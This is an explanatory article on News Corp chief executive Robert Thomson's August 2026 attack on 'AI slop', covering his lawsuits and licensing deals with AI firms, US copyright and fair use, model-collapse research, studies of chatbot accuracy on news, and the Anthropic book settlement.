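# News Corp's August 2026 attack on "AI slop", its lawsuits and its licensing deals

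## What Robert Thomson said in August 2026

News Corp is a media and information company based in New York. It publishes The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, newspapers in Britain and Australia, and HarperCollins books, and runs property websites in the United States and Australia. On 5 August 2026 its chief executive, Robert Thomson, presented the company's annual results to investors and spent part of the presentation attacking companies that build AI products with News Corp's articles. He said that without News Corp's journalists, authors and data, users would be "drowning in a slimy sea of AI slop". AI slop is low-quality text, images, audio or video that people make with AI and publish in bulk. Thomson also threatened further legal action, warned the customers of companies he accuses of theft, and said that more licensing deals with AI companies were coming.

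Thomson had a commercial interest in what he said. News Corp licenses its content to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. It is in court with Perplexity, which runs a search service that writes answers to questions, and with Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine and sells search data to other businesses. News Corp can charge more for its content if AI developers come to believe that they cannot do without professional journalism, or that using it without paying will get them sued. Thomson may still be right, but his interest is a reason to check each of his claims separately.

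### The company and its results

News Corp (2026) reported revenue of $9.03 billion for fiscal 2026 (1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026), up 7%. Total Segment EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), the company's main profit measure, rose 15% to $1.63 billion. Both figures were records for the businesses that News Corp still owns, which no longer include the Australian pay-television company Foxtel. Currency movements helped revenue, which grew 4% when they, acquisitions and disposals are excluded.

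| Segment | Main businesses | Revenue, $ million | EBITDA, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones | The Wall Street Journal, Barron's, data for businesses | 2,497 | 663 |
| Digital Real Estate Services | REA Group in Australia, Realtor.com in the US | 2,016 | 741 |
| Book Publishing | HarperCollins | 2,288 | 287 |
| News Media | The Times, The Sun, the New York Post, The Australian and other papers | 2,227 | 139 |
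| Other | Mainly head-office costs | – | −203 |
| Total | | 9,028 | 1,627 |

Property listings earned more than any other part of the company. News Media, which holds most of the newspapers, made about six cents of profit on each dollar of revenue, and its profit fell 9%. Even at Dow Jones, more than half the year's profit came from products for businesses, such as compliance and energy data, according to the chief financial officer, Lavanya Chandrashekar. So the record year is little evidence of whether journalism pays in the age of AI. The results include income from AI licences, but News Corp does not report it separately. It lists "higher content licensing revenues" among the reasons for growth at Dow Jones and News Media, without giving an amount.

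The company's own release is a better source for the profit figure than press coverage. Michael West Media's *‘Kleptomaniacs’* (2026), a wire story, gives $423 million as EBITDA for the year, but that figure covers only April to June.

### The claims, one at a time

Thomson made his case twice that day, in a written statement with the results and then, about half an hour later, in prepared remarks on a call with financial analysts. He named no opponent in the written statement, which is shorter, but on the call he named Perplexity and Brave and spent several sentences on Brave.

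He began with the premise that AI is only as useful and as trustworthy as its inputs. He had made a similar argument in August 2025, when, as Publishers Weekly reported, he said that AI companies need "varied and verifiable sources" and that firms spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, chips and energy ought to spend tens of millions or more on content. Few would deny that bad sources produce bad answers, but "only" is too strong, because a model's design and the way its developers train and check it also affect how far users can trust it. Even if the premise is true, it doesn't establish whose inputs an AI company needs or whether it has to pay for them.

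Thomson's sentence about slop is a claim about a hypothetical world in which News Corp's people have stopped working. He spoke of "our journalists, our authors, our data, our brands", which, read literally, means that News Corp alone stands between the public and the slop. That is hard to take seriously while Reuters, the BBC and thousands of other publishers exist. TheWrap's *News Corp CEO Warns of ‘Slimy Sea of AI Slop’* paraphrased him as speaking of professionally produced journalism and other creative work in general. Read that way, his claim raises a real question about how AI systems and the web depend on paid reporting.

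Thomson's complaint is about AI companies that take material without paying, not about machine-made content as such. Later in the same call, answering a question about books, he said that AI could transform audiobooks with a wider choice of voices and sound effects, and could make translation much cheaper.

On the call, Thomson accused Brave of theft. According to a transcript of News Corp's presentation, he said that Brave had used "masked" crawlers to copy articles and had then delivered near-verbatim copies to business customers. These are allegations by News Corp, which is in litigation with Brave. The wire story quotes Thomson as calling Brave's products "legally gormlessly sourced". The machine-made transcript has overlapping versions of the passage, one with that wording and another with "illegally, gormlessly sourced". He surely said "illegally", since the surrounding sentences accuse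 Brave of stealing.

Thomson then said that companies that buy from "these pirates" should know that they are "in possession of stolen goods". He said some of the world's better-known companies were among them, but did not name any. In the written statement, the promise to "pursue" applies to the companies that take the content, while their clients are told only that they "should know" what they hold. On its face, this warns customers but does not announce a lawsuit against any of them. "Stolen goods" is a term from the law of physical property, and whether copyright law treats buyers of copied text the same way is a separate question.

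Thomson's remaining claims concern business. OpenAI and Meta are paying partners, and neither contract is in dispute. Thomson also said that News Corp was in "advanced discussions" with several other "honorable" companies, but he gave no names, dates or sums. In February 2024 he told analysts that negotiations with AI companies were at an advanced stage, and the OpenAI agreement followed in May. In November 2025 the company again said that it expected to announce more partnerships, and it announced the Meta agreement in March 2026. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that when Thomson talks to investors about deals, he usually has a real deal in progress.

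### What the analysts drew out

Two analysts pressed Thomson on AI licences, and some of his most quoted lines come from his answers rather than from the script. David Karnovsky of JPMorgan noted that publishers had begun to question their AI agreements because of the effect on traffic to their own sites, and asked what Thomson had seen that made him confident the deals did no harm. Thomson replied that the agreements were confidential, and he offered no traffic figures. He said there were "significant deals in the pipeline", some with large AI companies and some with firms building products for a single industry. He also called OpenAI and Meta partners and "savvy distributors".

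According to the release of the same day, The Sun's digital audience fell from 87 million monthly users in June 2025 to 65 million in June 2026, and the New York Post's network fell from 90 million to 77 million. The figures don't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as changes in how search engines and social networks send readers to news. Still, the declines make Karnovsky's question fair, and Thomson didn't answer it.

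He then brought up litigation unprompted, saying it was "far from over". He said News Corp was focusing on companies that had scraped its content and on their clients, whether the clients had bought "knowingly or unknowingly". This goes further than the prepared text. TheWrap took it to mean that future legal action could reach beyond AI developers, which is a reasonable reading, although Thomson named no target and gave no date.

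Entcho Raykovski of Evans & Partners asked what profit margins the licences carried and whether Meta's payments had begun. Thomson said the Meta deal was "now part of the business" at both Dow Jones and the newspapers. He said more deals would come, "and hopefully not too much litigation", because OpenAI and Meta had set benchmarks for others to follow. Chandrashekar attributed the rise in Dow Jones's margin to sales to businesses and tight cost control, but neither she nor Thomson gave a margin for the licences.

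The hope for little litigation seems at odds with Thomson's prepared remarks. In them, he told investors that HarperCollins would probably benefit in the coming months from its share of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and that he expected "compelling cash-rich legal sequels". Perhaps the two are compatible, since a lawsuit can bring in money directly and the prospect of one can persuade the next company to sign a licensing deal. Thomson talked of wider action but named no new defendant on 5 August. News Corp had been in litigation with Perplexity since October 2024 and with Brave since March 2025.

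### From "wooing, not suing" to "woo and sue"

Under this policy, which Thomson calls "woo and sue", News Corp offers licences to AI companies that will pay and sues those that use its content without paying. His position was nearly the opposite in February 2024, when he told analysts on News Corp's *NWS Q2 2024 Earnings Call*, "We are wooing, not suing". The New York Times had recently sued OpenAI, and Thomson said media companies that preferred litigation were creating a gold rush for lawyers. In the press release issued with those results, News Corp also said it preferred "courtship to courtrooms". Thomson was already calling unapproved reuse of News Corp's content stealing, but he turned to lawsuits as a remedy only later.

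By July 2024, after News Corp had signed its OpenAI contract, Thomson was explicitly threatening to sue. In a staff memo that Capital Brief obtained, he wrote that he would "prefer to woo rather than sue", but added that "if we don't woo you, we may very well sue you". Roush (2024), summarising Capital Brief's reporting, noted that News Corp had considered joint action with the Times before that paper went ahead without it. So News Corp's preference for negotiation in early 2024 was less a matter of principle than it sounded. A month later, Tobitt (2024) reported in *News Corp has begun legal moves against ‘AI aggressors’, CEO reveals* that the company had started "legal steps" against AI firms that Thomson would not name.

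Two News Corp subsidiaries, Dow Jones and NYP Holdings, filed the first suit, against Perplexity, on 21 October 2024. Thomson still preferred deals to lawsuits, saying in a statement carried by the Australian trade magazine B&T that News Corp "would rather woo than sue". Brave sued News Corp in March 2025. Thomson responded that scraping articles and reselling them to Brave's customers was "blatant abuse, not fair use", according to Fidelity's *News Corp sued by Brave Software, a Google search engine rival*, but he was not yet attacking the customers themselves.

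AI developers' customers may have become targets in November 2025. PPC Land (2025) reported that Thomson described News Corp's approach as "wooing and suing" and said of anyone who had received stolen goods that "we intend to pursue you relentlessly". The remark followed his comments on the Anthropic case, which concerned pirated books, so he may have meant AI developers rather than their customers. Either way, he had spoken of stolen goods at least nine months before he did so in August 2026.

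In early 2026 the slogan varied between "woo or sue" and "woo and sue". In February Michael West Media's *Woo or sue* (2026) reported Thomson's talk of a "saltwater crocodile moat" around the company's content. In March he told a Morgan Stanley investor conference that News Corp had a "woo and a sue strategy", according to Roush's *WSJ parent CEO warns AI companies* (2026). AdNews' *Memo to AI* (2026) reports that he offered a discount there to companies that come forward and a penalty for those that resist. This is the clearest account he has given of how the two halves work together, with the cost of a lawsuit making a licence look cheaper than refusing one.

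Thomson again described the approach as "woo and sue", his slogan from the August call, at the annual shareholder meeting, which Walen (2026) reported on 8 November in *News Corp Reports Record Revenue, 42% Free Cash Flow Jump*. Lachlan Murdoch, who chairs the board, set out the same policy, telling shareholders that the company meant to work with businesses that respect its content while protecting its intellectual property.

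### How AI companies use news text

Thomson's word "stolen" covers several technical acts, which courts may treat differently. Most begin with scraping, the automatic copying of web pages in bulk. A program called a crawler requests a page as a browser would, saves the text, follows the links and repeats the process. Crawlers usually send a name with each request, and a publisher can post a file on its site asking crawlers with certain names to stay away, but a crawler can ignore it. A "masked" crawler, in Thomson's sense, hides its identity so the publisher cannot easily single it out and block it.

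A search company stores what its crawler collects in a search index, a database that it can query in a fraction of a second. Traditional search engines use an index to show links with a line or two of text. The company can also give other businesses access to the index through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send a query and get back links, short extracts or longer passages, often for a fee per request. The customer may never visit the publisher's site.

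AI developers use text in two main ways. One is training, in which a developer runs a very large amount of text through a language model before anyone uses it. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The finished model does not look articles up, although it can sometimes reproduce passages that appeared often enough in the training text. It has no information about events after its training ended.

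Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, fills that gap. When a user asks a question, the software searches an index and gives the model the question along with the passages that seem most relevant, which the model uses to write its answer. News articles are most valuable to both these systems and newspapers when they are new. RAG can involve copying at more than one point. According to Bloomberg Government's *Dow Jones, New York Post Sue Perplexity AI Over Model Inputs* (2024), the complaint against Perplexity alleges that the company copied articles into a RAG database and that its answers then reproduced some of them in full or in part.

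### What US copyright law gives a publisher

The US Copyright Act gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, chiefly to reproduce it, adapt it, distribute copies to the public, and perform or display it publicly. Anyone else needs permission, normally through a licence, which is a contract allowing particular uses, usually for payment. The rights cover how an author expresses something, not the facts themselves. If The Wall Street Journal breaks the news that a company has dismissed its chief executive, any news site may report it without copying the Journal's paragraphs. An AI answer that restates the facts in new words is therefore harder to challenge under copyright law than one that repeats sentences.

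A company can infringe by copying something itself. It can also bear secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for someone else's infringement, for instance because it knowingly contributed.

The main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence. The statute directs courts to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
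2. the nature of the copyrighted work, with factual writing getting less protection than fiction;
3. how much of the work the defendant used, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the potential market for the work or on its value, or market harm for short.

No single factor settles a case. Under the first factor, courts also ask whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new with a different purpose instead of replacing the original. Thomson's licences bring in income, but they can also be evidence of market harm. If AI companies already pay for news text, a publisher can argue that unpaid copying costs it sales in an existing market.

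A publisher that wins can claim its actual losses and the infringer's profits. If it registered the work in time, it can instead choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Section 504(c) of the Act gives the court discretion to award $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful. The minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves that it did not know, and had no reason to believe, that it was infringing. Each work counts once, however many times the defendant copied it. For 1,000 articles, the ordinary range is therefore $750,000 to $30 million, with a maximum of $150 million for wilful infringement. The parties can also dispute the number of works, because the statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. Maher (2024) reported in *News Corp seeks massive damages from AI firm Perplexity for stealing content* that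 the News Corp subsidiaries asked for the full $150,000 per work in their case against Perplexity.

A company that expects such a claim can sue first and ask for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on whether its conduct is lawful.

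## Would AI produce slop without professional journalism?

Copyright law can settle whether an AI company has to pay for News Corp's articles, but not whether the company needs them. Thomson's line about users drowning in slop is about need and depends on three premises: that an AI system's output can only be as good as the material that goes into it, that professional journalists, authors and data businesses supply good material, and that nothing else could replace them if they stopped.

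How well the premises hold up depends on how an AI company uses the text. Training can draw on articles of any age, and the archives would survive even if every newspaper closed. But a chatbot answering a question about today's news has to retrieve something written today. Thomson made this second point on the earnings call for the third quarter of fiscal 2026, when he said that AI engines need "constant updates" and are otherwise "merely retrospective", according to CEOInterviews' *Robert Thomson on AI inputs*.

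"Slop" here can also mean either poor answers from a chatbot or junk that people make with AI and publish on the web. Junk on the web can end up in a chatbot's answers, but measuring one kind of slop does not measure the other.

### Model collapse, step by step

The research on training that seems most helpful to Thomson concerns model collapse, the degradation that can occur when developers train models on the output of earlier models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) describes how developers could cause this by accident. People publish AI text on the web, developers scrape the web to train the next model, and people then publish that model's output too. If journalists stopped writing and AI text replaced their articles, the AI-generated share of each new scrape would grow.

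Suppose that one of 100 human-written articles is about a rural water board, and that a model learns the proportions exactly, so each article it writes has a 1% chance of being about the water board. The model writes 100 articles, and a second model learns from those alone.

The chance that none of the 100 articles is about the water board is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. In that case the second model has no articles on the subject to learn from, and neither it nor any later model can write about it. If two of the 100 articles are about the water board instead, the next model writes about it 2% of the time. Over many repetitions of the experiment the average share stays at 1%, but a run that reaches zero stays there. The water board has disappeared in about 53% of runs after two rounds of copying, 73% after five and 84% after ten. A subject that takes up 30 of the original 100 articles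 is almost certain to survive the first round. The models therefore lose rare subjects first, and for a while their output can look quite normal.

Besides bad luck in sampling, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error that build up over the generations. A model may be too limited to represent the data exactly, and training may fail to find the best version of the model.

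The same thing happens with quantities. Suppose the data follow a bell curve, and each generation estimates the curve's centre and spread from a finite sample that the previous generation produced. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a lower limit for how far the result drifts from the original after *T* generations:

1 − exp(−*T*² *d* / (128π*n*))

Here *d* is the effective number of dimensions in the data and *n* is the smallest sample size. The distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. With 100 dimensions and samples of 1,000, the limit is about 0.02 after ten generations and 0.92 after a hundred. The damage speeds up because each generation's sample already contains the previous generation's errors.

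Researchers first reported these effects in 2023 and 2024. According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues found that indiscriminate training on model output caused "irreversible defects", with rare events disappearing and the models' behaviour narrowing. Alemohammad and colleagues found that successive generations of models degenerated without fresh real data, a problem they called "Model Autophagy Disorder" (autophagy means self-eating). These experiments established that collapse can happen, but they are weaker evidence about commercial models, because developers who have human text can keep using it.

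### Keeping human text in the mix

If the 100 original articles stay in every training set alongside the 100 written by the latest model, the original article about the water board is always included, so the subject's share can never fall below one in 200. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, cites work showing that accumulating data this way breaks the cycle. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that even 1% real data makes a qualitative difference.

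Other results look much less comforting. *Context Collapse* describes a 2024 proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. The proof uses "collapse" in a different sense from the water-board example. There, the models get worse with every generation, while in the proof a model stops improving as its developer adds more data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* similarly counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. A model can meet that definition and still be useful. Thomson's image of drowning depends on models getting worse with every generation, which developers can avoid by keeping the archive.

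It is less clear how much human text models need. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* says the share must be high enough, and that collapse can appear within a few generations if it isn't. *ForTIFAI* (2025) has the most realistic set-up for a slow decline of journalism. Its training set grows every generation and new human text keeps arriving, but synthetic text arrives faster, so the human share shrinks. The experiment measures "time to failure", the number of rounds before performance drops below a set threshold. A press that shrinks year by year would be closer to this set-up than to the abrupt stop in Thomson's scenario.

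Developers can also be choosy about synthetic text. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes one procedure:

1. Start from a verified set of questions and answers, for example human-written ones.
2. Generate a large bank of new questions and pick a small batch aimed at the current model's weaknesses.
3. Have a strong, verified labeller supply the answers.
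4. Add the batch to everything verified so far, and train again from the same base model, not from the previous generation.

The last step keeps a fault in one generation's model from passing directly into the next. But *SynthSentry* points out that methods like this assume the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the text or has labels marking what is correct. A developer who has scraped a few billion web pages may have none of these.

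Thomson could use that to support his argument. A computer can check a proof or run a program to see whether it works, but a person has to ring the ministry to establish that a minister resigned an hour ago. For facts about the world, the verified label that these methods require is often a piece of reporting or something very close to it.

Still, "real" in this research means text that no model wrote, which includes court judgments, scientific papers, encyclopedia entries and forum arguments. None of the studies shows that newspapers matter more than these other sources. The research therefore supports a need for human writing, but gives no reason to think that professional journalism, let alone News Corp's, is irreplaceable.

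### Answering questions about today's news

Thomson's argument is stronger for retrieval. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on same-day news for fourteen days in February 2026. A language model turned stories from six regional BBC News services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, into 2,100 multiple-choice questions with five options each. With web search on, the chatbots answered 88% correctly on average. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 95.6%, and OpenAI's older and smaller GPT-4o mini did worst, with 69%. In a one-day check, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71% when the chatbots had no options to choose from.

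Suzgun and colleagues then switched off web search for the questions about the United States and Canada. Accuracy fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%, while random guessing would score 20%. A model that knows the background to a story can often guess the latest development, but it needs fresh text to report the news reliably.

Chatbots don't seem to need journalism from any one publisher. The BBC tells AI crawlers to stay away and has threatened legal action against companies that scrape it. OpenAI's GPT-5 cited the BBC in 0.2% of its answers and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, yet they scored 85% and 90% on questions drawn from BBC stories. They found the same facts elsewhere. If chatbots can answer accurately without citing the BBC, the literal reading of Thomson's claim, that News Corp's own staff keep AI from producing slop, is very hard to defend.

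This result doesn't refute the broader reading, because the sources that the chatbots used instead included Al Jazeera and The Guardian, which are also professional news organisations. English Wikipedia was the most cited site, but its volunteers rely heavily on published reporting for recent events. Removing one publisher doesn't test what would happen without all of them. Neither does switching off search, because that also removes government sites and eyewitness posts.

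A chatbot can get some of what journalists supply, such as weather warnings, official statistics, court rulings and company accounts, from the bodies that publish it. *Claude's ability to remix 'liquid content' is 'serious challenge for news media'* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a talk by Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, who had asked Claude about heatwaves in Britain. Claude gave him questions and answers, graphs he could filter by region, and warnings from the Met Office, the national weather service. Newman said that AI is very good at repackaging information, and that publishers see their future in original and distinctive work. Journalism is hardest to replace when a reporter finds out something that nobody meant to publish, or checks an official account against other evidence.

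Local reporting may be hard to replace too. In the BBC test, failures to find a source clustered around village-level incidents, local administration and people with little coverage elsewhere. Accuracy on the Hindi questions was only 79%, against 89% to 91% for the other services. Part of that gap comes from how search systems handle Hindi, and testing from American servers may have widened it. Still, it seems that a chatbot can do without one of the fifty outlets covering a summit but not the only outlet covering a council meeting.

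There is also some direct evidence that professional checking improves answers. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others on false stories that had little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and still rejected 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers do not choose stories at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of story they pick.

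### Bad sources and bad handling

If the trustworthiness of a chatbot's answers depended only on its sources, a chatbot with good sources would give good answers. Suzgun and colleagues used three language models as judges to sort the 1,497 errors in their test by cause.

| Cause of the error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found no relevant or sufficient source | 38.8% |
| Found a relevant source that gave different details | 32.7% |
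| Had the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
| Overrode the evidence with its own reasoning | 8.2% |
| Attached a fact to the wrong person, body or place | 4.5% |
| Misread the right source | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or periods | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

The top two rows make up 71.5% of the errors, but this is weaker support for Thomson's argument than it appears, because a source with different details is not necessarily a poor one. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, some models answered 10–12%, from English-language maritime reports, while the BBC's Hindi story gave 7%. The problem was a mismatch between question and source. The model itself also often writes the search query and chooses among the results, so even a retrieval error can be partly caused by the model.

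The chatbots did much worse on misleading questions. In a separate trial on US and Canadian news, Suzgun and colleagues added one false detail to each question. Four models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these, although the same news was still on the web. GPT-5 answered as if the false detail were true 64% of the time.

Journalists who graded answers by hand found faults of both kinds. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a study with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 45% of the 2,709 answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by problems with accuracy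 at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three.

The testers had told the chatbots to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, so good sources were usually available. Sometimes the source was old. In an answer to a BBC tester, Copilot described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, based on a BBC article from 2006. In other cases the source was fine and the chatbot garbled it. Copilot named Francis as the current pope in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Perplexity reworded a union leader's statement from a BBC report and presented it as a direct quotation. Of the answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in those quotations.

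Like News Corp, the broadcasters have an interest here, because they were grading products that compete with them for audiences. The EBU also used the results to call for more control over how AI companies use its members' work. But few people are better placed to notice an altered quotation than the staff of the organisation that published the original. The study also found improvement in the BBC's share of the tests, where the proportion of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later.

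A larger test in 2026 provides more direct evidence against the claim that AI is "only as trustworthy as its inputs". Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* covers 12,542 answers from four chatbots on politics, foreign affairs, the economy and other subjects. About 30% contained at least one factual error. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) puts the figure for questions about elections at nearly 36%. Claude had the best sources of the four by Forum AI's measure, but 41% of its answers contained an error, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's. In one case, Claude attributed two quotations to Raul Grijalva, who had died months earlier. NPR, the American public radio network, had attributed them to the politician Adelita Grijalva.

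Forum AI used AI judges, which agreed with its human experts 86% of the time, so small differences between chatbots mean little, but the gap between 9% and 41% is large. These error rates are consistent with the high scores in the BBC test, where each question depended on a single fact. An answer that makes 20 separate claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, has about a one-in-three chance of containing a mistake.

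Poor sources also make AI answers worse. Forum AI found that 15% of answers, and 35% of those on foreign policy, cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet. In one example, Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, on the United States' form of government. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked Copilot in Mandarin how many people had signed a petition to impeach Taiwan's president. Copilot repeated a false figure from AmigoNews.net, part of a network of fake news sites that the Chinese government reportedly controls.

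Professional outlets can also feed falsehoods to chatbots. In June 2025, The Telegraph and News Corp's Australian site News.com.au carried a claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux denied that any of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. NewsGuard, which had given News.com.au a perfect trust score of 100, found that chatbots treated the claim as fact because so many reliable outlets had spread it. According to NewsGuard, chatbots tend to reflect what is most widespread online rather than what is most accurate. If so, professional content helps when most of it is right, but an error that many outlets repeat becomes harder to correct.

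These error rates don't show whether people would be better off without the chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters working with NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots failed to challenge the falsehood in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed in 18 of 120 searches, or 15%, though NPR counted a search as a failure only when the relevant links on the first page contained only false information. The AI summaries above the search engines' links did worse than the links. Google objected that the questions were rare and that NPR had counted some useful answers as failures.

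Other comparisons had mixed results. The UK AISI, a government institute that studies AI risks, found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot learned almost exactly as much as people who used internet search. But in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), eleven chatbots repeated false claims about the news more than 28% of the time. That is four times the failure rate in the NPR test, which used different claims and chatbots. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked chatbots questions daily for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots repeatedly presented old information as current. Fresher sources would help with this, provided the chatbot identifies which source is newer.

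### How much slop there is, and who makes it

No instrument measures slop directly. AI detectors estimate only whether a machine wrote a text, so they could flag a careful article that a reporter translated with AI and miss a worthless one that a person wrote.

The same caution applies to a 2025 audit of 1,500 American newspapers by Russell and colleagues, which Suzgun and colleagues cite. It found that AI had written about 9% of new articles in whole or in part. Most of these articles appeared in smaller, local outlets, and the newspapers rarely told readers that AI had been used. Thomson's argument depends on distinguishing professional journalism from AI text, but some newspapers already publish both.

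A detector's mistakes can change such a figure a lot. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI articles and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it flags 9% of all articles, the true share is (9 − 1) / (95 − 1), or 8.5%. If it wrongly flags 5% of human articles instead, the true share is (9 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 4.4%, about half the share flagged. False alarms matter most when AI text is scarce, because there are more human articles to flag by mistake.

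The amount published is also a poor guide to what people read, watch or hear. The music streaming service Deezer reports that it receives tens of thousands of fully AI-generated tracks a day, but those tracks account for only a small share of what its users play.

The contrast is a little unfair to AI music, because uploads are new each day while streams cover Deezer's whole catalogue, including decades of hits. Most new songs by unknown humans probably attract few listeners too. Deezer also labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations. That sorting shielded listeners from the flood of AI uploads, and News Corp could not have done the same by supplying AI developers with better text.

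The main difficulty with Thomson's argument, as an account of slop in the everyday sense, is that people publish slop because it costs almost nothing and may bring in advertising money, royalties or political influence. A model trained on excellent newspapers would write their slop more fluently. NPR notes that at least one pro-Kremlin site has increased its output with generative AI, and better training data would not have discouraged its owners. Content farms would stay in business even if every AI company signed a licence with News Corp.

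Once junk is online, a search system can only return a reliable account of an event if somebody has written one. The Copilot answer about Taiwan shows what can happen when a fake news site gets into the results. A reasonable version of Thomson's claim would be that without paid reporting, chatbots would find less worth retrieving about recent events, and propagandists would have less competition. That would be a serious loss even if AI could still produce more than slop.

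### News Corp's own use of AI

News Corp uses generative AI itself. Its American property site, Realtor.com, has launched a conversational search feature called RealAssist AI, which lets people search for a home by describing what they want. On the August call Chandrashekar, the chief financial officer, named the feature among the innovations that keep people coming back to the site. Thomson, speaking just before her, said that nobody in the property market wants "housing hallucinations", and credited the site's success to proprietary information that no AI company can legally scrape. This fits his general view that AI is worth having when the material it draws on is good.

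On the same call, Thomson was more enthusiastic about AI audiobook voices and cheaper translation, and he expected the voices to make the company's intellectual property more valuable. He was talking mostly about the future. HarperCollins' audiobook revenue grew 16% in the quarter, but Thomson linked that growth to Spotify's expansion into audiobooks and Audible's response to it, not to synthetic narrators.

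HarperCollins would be using AI on books it has the rights to publish, so this isn't hypocritical, but it does blur the contrast between human professionals and slop. Slop publishers also want cheap narration and translation. Whether a HarperCollins audiobook is any better will depend on the book and on how carefully someone listens to the recording before it goes on sale.

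## The Anthropic book settlement and the law on training

HarperCollins also expects money from Anthropic, which took its books without asking. On News Corp's earnings call in February 2026, Thomson said that the publisher and its authors "naturally expect to receive our fair share" of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic had agreed to pay, according to CEOInterviews' *Robert Thomson on AI copyright*. In May he again said that News Corp expected its "fair share of the proceeds", but he has not said how much that would be.

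The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024. News Corp did not bring the case, but HarperCollins benefits because *Bartz v. Anthropic* became a class action, in which a few named claimants sue on behalf of everyone in the same position.

### Bought books and pirated books

Anthropic bought print books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It also downloaded roughly seven million copies of books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) in 2021 and the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi) in 2022, according to The Next Web's *Bloomsbury among publishers in line for payout from Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement*. It kept the files in a permanent digital library, from which staff could choose texts for training.

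In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled on each of these acts separately. He held that training Claude on the books was fair use because the model used what it learned from them to produce new text. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave its users copies of their books. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use because Anthropic had replaced each paper copy it owned with a digital one and had not shared the files outside the company.

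Alsup ruled against Anthropic on the pirated library. He held that a plan to train a model did not entitle Anthropic to take books it could have bought, and that buying a copy of a book later did not remove its liability for taking it, although it might reduce the damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic still faced a trial over how it had acquired the books.

Anthropic has described the ruling more broadly. When the settlement won approval, its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, called the decision a landmark showing "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law", according to Fortune (2026). One trial judge reached that conclusion about one company's models, in a case with no evidence of copied output.

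News Corp's book publisher, HarperCollins, will receive money from the case, but the ruling gives it little help in arguing that AI companies have to pay for training. If Alsup is right, an AI company can buy one copy of every HarperCollins title, scan it and train on it without a licence. HarperCollins would earn only the price of one copy per title.

### How HarperCollins joined the class

In July 2025, Alsup certified a class made up of those who owned the right to reproduce any book that Anthropic had downloaded from LibGen or PiLiMi. Each book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identification number, and it had to be registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Publishers usually hold the exclusive right to print and sell a book, and authors who are owed royalties have a "beneficial" interest in that right, so both belonged to the class. The final list has 482,460 works, far fewer than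 the seven million files, because many files were duplicates and many books were not registered in time.

Certification greatly increased the damages Anthropic could face. For 482,460 works, statutory damages would total $362 million at the minimum of $750 per work, $14.5 billion at the ordinary maximum of $30,000, and $72.4 billion at the maximum of $150,000 for wilful infringement. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the certification, but the two sides settled in August 2025, before the court had ruled.

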